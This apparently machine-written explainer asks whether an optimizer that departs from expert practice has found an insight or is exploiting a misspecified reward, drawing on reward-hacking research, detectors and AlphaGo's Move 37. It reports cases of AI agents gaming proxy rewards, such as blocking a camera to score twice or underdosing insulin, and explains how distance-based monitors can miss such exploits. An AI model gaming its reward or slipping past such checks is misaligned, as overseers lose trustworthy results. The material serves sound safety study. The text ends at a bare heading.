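# When an optimizer disagrees with cautious experts: insight or a misspecified reward?

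## What can it mean when an optimizer and the experts disagree?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Engineers have used it to play board games, run data centres and control the plasma in fusion reactors, and researchers have tried it in medicine and finance. These programs sometimes do things that no experienced practitioner would do. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move that shocked professionals and helped it win the game. The AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, gave advice that critics disputed.

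A deviation is a case where the optimizer picks an action that the experts would not. The overseer is the person or body that must then decide whether to trust the action, test it or block it. This decision is hard because a deviation can come from a real discovery, a badly written score, or several other causes, and these can look the same from outside.

### Policy, reward, return, horizon and proxy

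A robot that tidies a house has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as picking up a mug if there is one on the floor. After each step, it receives a numerical reward, which might be one point for every object cleared away. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, defines the return as the cumulative reward, so the robot's return for an evening is its total points from that evening. The optimizer is the learning procedure that searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

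The horizon is how far ahead the optimizer counts the consequences of an action. A designer can set it to a fixed number of steps, or can shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discounted total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.9 means about 10.

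A householder wants a robot to keep the house clean and put everything where it belongs. No sensor measures that, so the designer rewards a measurable proxy, such as a low count of visible objects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the robot may then hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

Reward misspecification is the gap between the reward as written and the outcome its designers want. A proxy can differ from the true goal without causing harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines misspecification as beginning when the proxy no longer ranks outcomes in the same order as the true goal. For example, if the reward depends only on how many objects are visible, a mug under the sofa scores the same as a mug in the cupboard, so an optimizer may choose the sofa because it is nearer.

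Behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the intended goal is an exploit, or reward hacking. A departure from expert practice that serves the intended goal better is an insight. Both definitions depend on the intended goal, which the optimizer has no access to. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding a loophole is a good result for a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm works, because it shows that the search succeeded.

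### A two-step example

Suppose a program can take one of two actions. The cautious action, which the experts would choose, gives a reward of 5 now and nothing later. The odd action gives a reward of -2 now and 10 later. A program that maximizes its total reward, with no discounting, chooses the odd action because its total is 8 and the cautious action's is 5.

People should be glad of this only if the later gain of 10 is real. The sensor that reports it may be right, or it may be misreading a loss of 10.

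| | Reward now | Later reward, as scored | Total score | Later result, in fact | Total, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious act | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Odd act, sensor correct | −2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Odd act, sensor misread | −2 | 10 | 8 | −10 | −12 |

The optimizer's unusual action is an insight if the sensor is correct, but an exploit if the sensor is misread, in which case it leaves people 17 points worse off than caution would have. The optimizer receives the same numbers and makes the same choice in both cases, so watching it cannot show whether the action is an insight or an exploit.

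Let p be the probability that the later 10 is real. The odd act is then worth 8p − 12(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.85. The program would choose the odd act even with a broken sensor, so seeing it make that choice does not change p, and the overseer needs evidence from something other than the behaviour and the score.

The same difficulty appears in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center. It describes a model that predicts very accurately what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays or someone tampers with the cameras so that it only seems to stay. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem for strategies that humans cannot follow. Such a strategy may be a good one that nobody had found, or a bad one that leads into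 unfamiliar situations where the reward is wrong, and they warn against assuming that people can tell which. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's celebrated move and a robot's cheating on one spectrum, and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

### Five explanations, and what each predicts

In practice, the disagreement has at least five possible explanations, not only the two the example allows. They can produce the same act, but what else an overseer would expect to find depends on which explanation is correct.

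The optimizer may have found a better strategy. If so, the intended outcome improves on a measure that wasn't used in training, and the improvement holds up under close study. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, is a clear example. It sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Strong players had long avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad players. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls that at the end of each day the team gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held, and they still lost. If the overbets had depended on surprise, they should have become less effective once the professionals could study them. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes play. Winning money was also nearly the whole goal, so there was little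 room for the program's score to diverge from it.

The reward may omit or mismeasure something. In that case, the score rises while an independent check of the outcome shows no gain or a loss, and the odd behaviour no longer scores well once the designer repairs the reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot flipped the block over. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such mistakes by type. A designer may give the right considerations the wrong weights, such as by rewarding a tidying robot too much for speed relative to avoiding breakages. The designer may also use the wrong measure for the right concept, such as by counting visible objects to measure tidiness, or measure over too narrow a domain, such as only the living room.

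The optimizer may have the right reward but overestimate an action's value. An optimizer that learns from records has to guess the value of actions that the records rarely contain, and some guesses will be too high. If this is the explanation, deviations should cluster where data are sparse, and when someone tries the action, its score should be lower than the optimizer estimated. In the two-step example, the later reward was forecast to be 10 but turns out to be 1, so the odd act's recorded total is −1, even though every sensor reads correctly.

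The experts may have information that the system lacks. For example, much of what a doctor learns by talking to a patient never reaches the record. If this explains the disagreement, the experts' choices should help predict outcomes even among cases with identical recorded data.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a test on that prediction and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared doctors' decisions to admit or discharge with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula that uses nine facts about the patient. They paired patients who matched on all nine, swapped the two doctors' decisions within each pair, and counted the errors. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those facts, swapping should reduce errors about as often as it adds them. Among 1,000 matched pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse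 and 2 made them better. Yet simple cut-offs on the score matched or exceeded the doctors' overall accuracy. So a system can outperform experts on average and still lack information they have. Here, that information may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding and are not in the formula.

The test has a limit that matters for treatment decisions. It treats the expert's choice as a forecast, but the choice of a drug dose also changes the outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not allow for such choices.

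Finally, the experts may want something other than what the optimizer is maximizing, or may weigh harms differently, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still choose differently. In the same emergency data, doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and they made the correct decision 55% of the time. A rule that admitted only patients who scored above 7 was correct 79% of the time. But it would have sent home about 27% of those who went on to need urgent treatment, be readmitted or die, against about 1% for the doctors. Anyone who thinks missing a bleed is far worse than admitting someone unnecessarily will side with the doctors, but a count of correct decisions treats the two errors as equally bad.

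In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, describes such a difference. Diplodocus, a program from Meta AI, tended to open as Germany with a fleet, which left its border with France weak. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would raise their average results by copying it. He still does not play the full opening, because he finds it "uncomfortably committal" and hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. The program maximized its average result, while Zijlstra also cares about avoiding disasters.

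This last explanation overlaps with misspecification. If the designers built the system to serve people who care about disasters, a reward that counts only averages is misspecified. If they wanted the best average, the experts are aiming at the wrong target. Observing the experts more closely will not always show which is the case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine what it wants and how well it plans, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. For example, a doctor who declines a treatment may be guarding against a rare harm or may be mistaken about the odds. To tell which, someone has to assume something about what the doctor values, or ask the doctor.

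### Misspecification, estimation error and failure to generalize

Three kinds of failure in learning systems need different fixes but are easy to confuse, because all three make a seemingly competent program behave oddly.

The way to fix a misspecified reward is to write a better one. More data or a stronger optimizer will not help and may make the results worse. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong task, where a weaker one would have stayed closer to what the designer meant.

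Estimation error means that the optimizer wrongly predicts how much reward its actions will earn. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, produced it with a simulated hopping robot. They recorded a million steps of a trained expert's behaviour and had a second program learn from the recording alone, without trying any actions itself. The second program soon chose actions that the expert never took, its estimates of their value diverged, and it failed at the task. This can happen even when the estimates are not too high on average, because an optimizer picks the action with the highest estimate and so tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated.

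A program that can experiment corrects such mistakes by trying the action and recording the poor result. A program that learns only from old records can't do this, so a common strategy, according to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), is to keep its policy close to actions that the data support. This discourages untried actions, including good ones.

The optimizer may instead have failed to generalize. In that case, the reward is correct and the program does well in training, but what it has learned doesn't match the goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert partner visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed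 that one too, skilfully avoiding obstacles while incurring repeated penalties.

The remedy here is more varied training. In another of their experiments, an agent gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this.

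The recorded reward can help show which fault is present, since it stays high when the optimizer exploits a flawed reward but falls below the forecast when the optimizer has overestimated an action. The sphere-following agent's score was plainly negative. This check is imperfect because a proxy can also hold up in training and fail only in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore treats misspecification and misgeneralization as distinct problems but acknowledges that their failures can look alike. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can occur together, since designers may specify the goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly from it.

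### Why long horizons sharpen the problem

In the two-step example, the benefit of the odd act comes entirely in the second step. When the program chooses, the expert sees it take a loss of 2 and pass up a sure 5.

The weight given to future rewards can by itself determine whether the program disagrees with the experts. With a discount factor of 0.7, the later 10 is worth 7 when the decision is made, and the two acts tie at 5. Below 0.7 the program would agree with the cautious experts and above it would disagree, though nothing about the world has changed. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, a fork where one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the preferred branch switches as the discount factor passes 0.5. So some disagreements may arise only because the designer chose a longer horizon than practitioners use.

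Planning over a longer horizon also delays the evidence of whether a move was good. Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland and so could no longer build new units. Much later it retook the territory and finished in an extremely strong position. An expert asked to approve or veto the retreat at the time would have seen only the loss.

The delay can also hide an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in, so the designers' intended course earns a little under 1. But there are two blocks, and an agent that first pushes one in front of the camera can then score with both. The detour loses a few hundredths of a point and looks clumsy at the time. This behaviour became more likely as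 the researchers lengthened the horizon over which the agent optimized. An agent that optimized one step at a time under their proposed method, MONA, did not learn it. More steps give a program more room to disturb the instruments used to evaluate it, and take it further into situations its overseers have never seen.

The optimizer's value estimates can also be wrong. A learning program commonly calculates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to its estimate of the value of what comes next, which in turn depends on later estimates. An error about a rare situation late in the chain therefore carries back to the first decision. The action that looks worst now but best in the long run depends most on those later estimates, and if few people have ever taken it, there are few records to check the estimates against.

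## Does distance from expert behaviour reveal a misspecified reward?

An overseer who cannot directly judge whether an unusual action is good can still measure how far it departs from what experts do. If a system doses patients or steers cars very differently from the people who normally do so, the difference might be a sign that the reward is wrong. Researchers have built detectors and training penalties on this idea. It has some basis, because optimizers tend to overestimate the value of unusual actions and designers usually check a proxy reward only against ordinary behaviour.

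### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose a hospital compares 25 equally good treatments. It estimates the benefit of each in points, with a standard error of 10, so a typical estimate is off by about 10 points. Each estimate is unbiased, but the hospital picks the treatment with the highest one, and the highest of 25 such estimates is on average about two standard errors above the truth. The chosen treatment therefore seems about 20 points better than the rest, an advantage that should disappear when it is tested in a new trial.

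*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. The same thing happens when someone tests many trading strategies on old prices and keeps the best.

A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows that the options need not be equal. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate is at least as large as the truly best option's, which is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased.

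Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors shared by all the estimates also reduce the disappointment, because they raise or lower every estimate together.

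The curse is worst for rare actions. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but doctors use one often and the other seldom, so their estimates have standard errors of 2 and 10 points. Each treatment will have the higher estimate half the time. When the common treatment does, its estimate is on average about 0.3 points too high, compared with about 8 points for the rare treatment when it has the higher estimate. An optimizer that recommends what experts seldom do is often relying on an estimate like the rare treatment's.

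Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation. If the hospital believes that true benefits vary between treatments with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its estimates have a standard error of 10, it should keep 25/(25 + 100), or a fifth, of any apparent advantage, so a 20-point lead becomes 4 points. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior, and there may be little to base it on for a treatment that nobody has tried.

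The curse is a reason to discount a surprising estimate, but not to reject the action. In the example of 25 treatments, the treatment with the highest estimate is exactly as good as the others, so a patient who receives it is no worse off but doesn't get the predicted improvement.

### How a good proxy stops tracking the goal

Fresh data correct the optimizer's curse but not a flawed proxy, which can look sound for a long time before it fails. When humans drive, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow, because cars move faster when roads are clear and commutes are short. But human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a highway on-ramp, so ordinary traffic includes almost no cases where a stopped car lets the highway flow faster while everyone behind it waits. An optimizer rewarded for average speed may discover such a case.

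*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a flawed reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people want, s is a spurious feature that the reward also counts, and α is the weight on q. Suppose α is 0.8. If ordinary behaviour varies q between 0 and 10 and s only between 0 and 1, differences in the score come almost entirely from q. But if an optimizer finds a way to push s to 100, that earns 20 points, while raising q from 0 to 10 earns only 8. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

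How badly the proxy fails depends on how common its extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, modelled the score as true value plus error. If very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true value, true value keeps rising as an optimizer pushes the score higher. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme ones are comparatively common) and extreme true values are much rarer, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. In the limit, the selected outcomes are no better on average than outcomes picked without looking at the score.

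*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that training on a proxy reward commonly raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. So a policy may outperform the experts after training has moved it some distance from their practice, then get worse as the same training moves it further away.

### Nine flawed rewards and the first detectors

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), whose classification of reward mistakes appears above, was also an early experimental study of reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these proxies and scored the agents on a separate true reward.

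For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents became more capable. Even then, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments. The researchers increased capability mainly by using larger neural networks, but they also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

In four of the five cases, the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, smaller networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks past a certain size instead stopped the car on the on-ramp, which raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have seen no trend that predicted this change.

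The researchers therefore asked whether a detector could spot bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, which humans had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. At intervals during each run, the detector measured how much the two policies' probabilities for each action differed in the same situation. It then took either the average or the range of these differences across the run.

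The table gives results for one measure of difference, the Hellinger distance. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
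| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Both detectors did well on some tasks and poorly on others. A third, which averaged a different measure, scored 45.2% on the COVID-19 task, slightly worse than guessing. The problematic policies in that task mostly differed in when they tightened restrictions, which may be why the range worked better than the average. But an overseer would need to know the kind of flaw in advance to choose the right detector.

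The samples were also small. The first task has only 21 possible pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing one pair changes the score by nearly 5 percentage points. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and dropped the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

### What later detectors changed

Much of the later work concerns large language models, where the suspicious behaviour is a piece of text or code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that detectors for such models cannot rely only on counting how often a system visits each state, and must also examine meaning and the models' internal representations.

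Some newer methods still rely on distance. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses one as a baseline, an autoencoder trained on 2,156 episodes that experts had marked as free of hacking. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and this one flags an episode if the reconstruction error exceeds the 90th percentile. Such a threshold flags about a tenth of episodes even when none contains a hack.

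Another approach compares a system's attempts with one another. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) contains 517 recorded coding sessions. A detector receives a group of sessions, picks out those that seem to involve hacking, and describes the hack in its own words. A separate language model then checks the description against a list of known hacks. Unlike the 2022 detectors, this detector has to identify what went wrong. Comparison within a group is less reliable when most of the sessions share an exploit, because sessions without it are then the outliers.

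A better detector cannot make up for missing evidence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for models trained with an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. As in the two-step example, the training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so a monitor that has only that record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

### Reward hacking relative to a trusted policy

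The 2022 detectors compared actions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed also comparing the situations a policy reaches, and used the trusted policy to define reward hacking.

Let R be the true reward, P the proxy and π₀ the trusted policy. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues call P a correlated proxy if its correlation with R is positive across the states and actions that π₀ visits:

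r = E₀[ (P − mean of P)/σ_P × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0

Here E₀ is the average over those visits, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. This does not constrain the proxy where the trusted policy never goes.

Now let J(π, R) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, again with discounting. Reward hacking occurs when someone optimizes π for a correlated proxy and the result is worse than the trusted policy:

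J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

This definition makes clear what counts as doing badly on the intended goal. A mediocre policy that still beats the trusted one is not hacking. It compares true rewards, which an overseer usually cannot see. Distance is not part of the definition and is used only to limit the risk.

To do that, Laidlaw and colleagues train a policy to maximize the proxy minus a penalty:

J(π, P) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²)

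The χ² term measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the trusted policy's. For each state and action, it squares the difference in how often the two policies visit, then divides by how often the trusted policy visits. An increase from 50% of the time under the trusted policy to 60% under the new one adds 0.02, while an increase from 1% to 11% adds 1. The penalty is therefore heaviest for moves into states and actions the trusted policy seldom visits. It is lighter overall when the proxy is more closely correlated with the goal.

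The researchers tested the method in the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose simulators, on a small chatbot, and in a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
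|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions only | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy reward produced a policy worse than the trusted one in all five environments. With the penalty on states and actions visited, every policy improved on the trusted one. The penalized policies achieved roughly 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% in the COVID-19 simulator. In that simulator, staying near the trusted policy avoided a policy worse than the trusted one but gave up most of the possible gain.

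These figures show the method at its best, because the researchers picked the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could do this in practice, because the true reward is unknown. Their method trains a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and it improved worst-case results.

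Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some states that the trusted policy never visited. The method uses a neural network to estimate how far the two policies differ, and these visits occurred partly because that network had received too little training. More training greatly reduced them. In the COVID-19 and glucose simulators, the network detected no such visits, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed rare events. An overseer who relies on distance is therefore relying on another estimate, which may be least accurate for rare behaviour.

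### Small distances can hide serious exploits

The glucose simulator shows why the choice of distance matters. The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that was only slightly more likely than the trusted one to give a little less insulin at each step. Its actions looked close to normal, but the small reductions added up. The patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

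Suppose, for example, that a patient has a 1% chance at each step of entering an unrecoverable state under the trusted policy, and a 2% chance under the new one. The two policies are almost indistinguishable at any single step, but after 100 steps about 37% of patients are still safe under the trusted policy and about 13% under the new one. Laidlaw and colleagues used a construction like this to prove that a very wide class of penalties on differences in actions cannot guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the trusted one.

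Measuring the states visited solves that version of the problem, but not every version. The usual penalty in training language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome is under the new policy than under the old one. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while keeping this divergence arbitrarily small.

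Suppose that under the trusted policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million cases and average 2,000. A new policy that produces them once in 100 cases, and otherwise behaves like the trusted policy, raises the average score by about 20 points at a divergence of about 0.08. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 cases, the average rises by the same 20 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. If those scores come from a faulty sensor, the whole gain is false, and an overseer could read thousands of cases without seeing a bad one.

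This proof shows what is possible, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in the two reward models they tested, whose scores looked light-tailed. The highest-scoring text they could find for one model would have raised a policy's average score by less than 0.03 if the policy produced it 1% of the time, and the divergence would have been over 13. They caution that later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

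The trusted policy can be unreliable because it is often a learned imitation of trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to the imitation does not guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose a surgeon would never perform a certain operation. A program trained on the surgeon's records may still give that operation a 1% chance, because it hasn't seen enough records to rule the operation out. A new policy that performs the operation 1% of the time matches the imitation exactly, yet its KL divergence from the surgeon is infinite.

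The gap is widest in new situations, where a good imitator ought to be unsure what the surgeon would do. Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an ideal imitator, even if the people being imitated would never act that way. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model and found a milder version of the problem, which they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

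### Large distances can be improvements

Laidlaw and colleagues' framework also shows what an overseer can and cannot infer when a new policy is far from the trusted one. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward under the trusted policy, and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The part of the true reward that the proxy predicts then rises by 0.8 of the true reward's standard deviation. The rest is uncorrelated with the proxy under the trusted policy, and the new policy may raise or lower it. Liu and colleagues derived the lowest possible change in the true reward, and the same algebra gives the highest.

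| Distance from the trusted policy (χ²) | Lowest possible change in true reward | Highest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 5 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
| 10 | −1.0 | +2.6 |

As the distance grows, the range widens equally in both directions around 0.8. At a distance of 2, the overseer can be sure of some improvement. At 10, the policy may be a serious exploit or a better strategy than the proxy suggests. Where the trusted policy never goes, the correlation sets no limit on the true reward. Distance therefore shows where there is little or no evidence for the proxy, but not whether the optimizer or the experts are right.

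A guarantee based on closeness will also miss some real improvements. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy beats the trusted one on both the proxy and the true reward without visiting unfamiliar states, yet their bound cannot certify any policy as an improvement. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar drawback of stopping training early. Its rule stops training as soon as any plausible version of the true reward would begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

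Some policies that researchers have labelled hacks could also pass for insights. In the 2022 COVID-19 experiment, the more capable policy tightened social distancing earlier than the weaker one, before clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The policy counts as misaligned only because the true reward included the political cost of acting early, which the proxy left out. A public health official who cared only about illness and the burden of restrictions would have called it a better strategy.

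Two of the studies that used the glucose simulator define the true reward differently. Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the goal and the cost of insulin as the flawed proxy, so their hack was a policy that gave too little insulin. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* considered a patient with little money and defined the true reward as the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Its proxy was health risk, and its hack was a policy that reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. Whether that policy is an exploit depends on what the patient wants, so measuring its distance from ordinary dosing cannot settle the question.

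## Why were AlphaGo's strange moves sound, and which were not?

In the board game Go, unlike in insulin dosing, people agree on what counts as success. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. So when a Go program chooses a move that human experts think is bad, the dispute is usually about whether the move helps to win, and later, stronger programs can help to settle it.

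### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's 37th move of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players normally press a stone on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo played on the fifth line to press one on the fourth. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that this seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting it. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Google later reported that, based on its data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

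*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo could choose such a move. It describes an earlier version of the program, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The researchers first trained a network on 30 million positions from online games to predict the human player's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. A second network began as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its reward was 0 during the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A third, the value network, learned from self-play games to predict the winner from any position.

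During a game, AlphaGo simulates many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, P is the probability that the human-imitating network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Each evaluation combines the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search finishes, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

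Suppose a familiar move has a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.10, an odd move has a P of 0.0001 and a Q of 0.16, and the bonus u equals P/(1 + N). After 99 trials, the familiar move's bonus has shrunk to 0.005, so its total, Q + u, is 0.105. The odd move has almost no bonus, but after a single trial its total is 0.16. The search will keep returning to it unless further trials lower its Q.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers from this design that Move 37's high evaluation must have come from the value network, because the quick simulated games imitate human play. Bailey also argues that AlphaGo could easily have missed the move. A move's value counts only after the search has tried it, and the search is slow to try moves with a very low prior probability (P).

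Silver and colleagues had a network that played better than the one trained to imitate humans, but using it to guide the search made AlphaGo weaker. They suggest this is because humans consider a wide range of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore used what it had learned from human games to choose which moves to explore first, and what it had learned from self-play to evaluate them.

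### What the move was worth

Move 37 was a good move that professionals had wrongly dismissed, but it did not decide the game. KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, would have played the same move after one other exchange of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). A more recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. But KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over that move and the next few. Lee's reply was also sound, and AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good.

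The 1 in 10,000 figure measured how unusual the move was for humans, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4. That move won Lee the game, but Go Magic reports that, according to today's much stronger programs, it should not have worked.

### Why the result could settle the disagreement

AlphaGo was rewarded for winning games, and wins also decided the match, so its reward was almost identical to its designers' goal. A misspecified reward was therefore an unlikely explanation for a strange move. The main alternative to a real insight was that AlphaGo had overestimated the move.

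Self-play reduced that risk too. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on complete human games, it memorized the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen but 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game, and the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. The network now did almost as well on new games as on old ones, so it had learned something general about Go. Researchers in few other fields can generate so many new trials.

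Every game also ended in a clear result. The version that Silver and colleagues describe won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. But these results are evidence about AlphaGo's policy as a whole, not about each move. AlphaGo might well have won game 2 with a different 37th move, so winning does not by itself show that the move was good. KataGo's later analysis is more direct evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because KataGo also learned by playing against itself and could share some of AlphaGo's mistakes.

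### Slack moves when ahead

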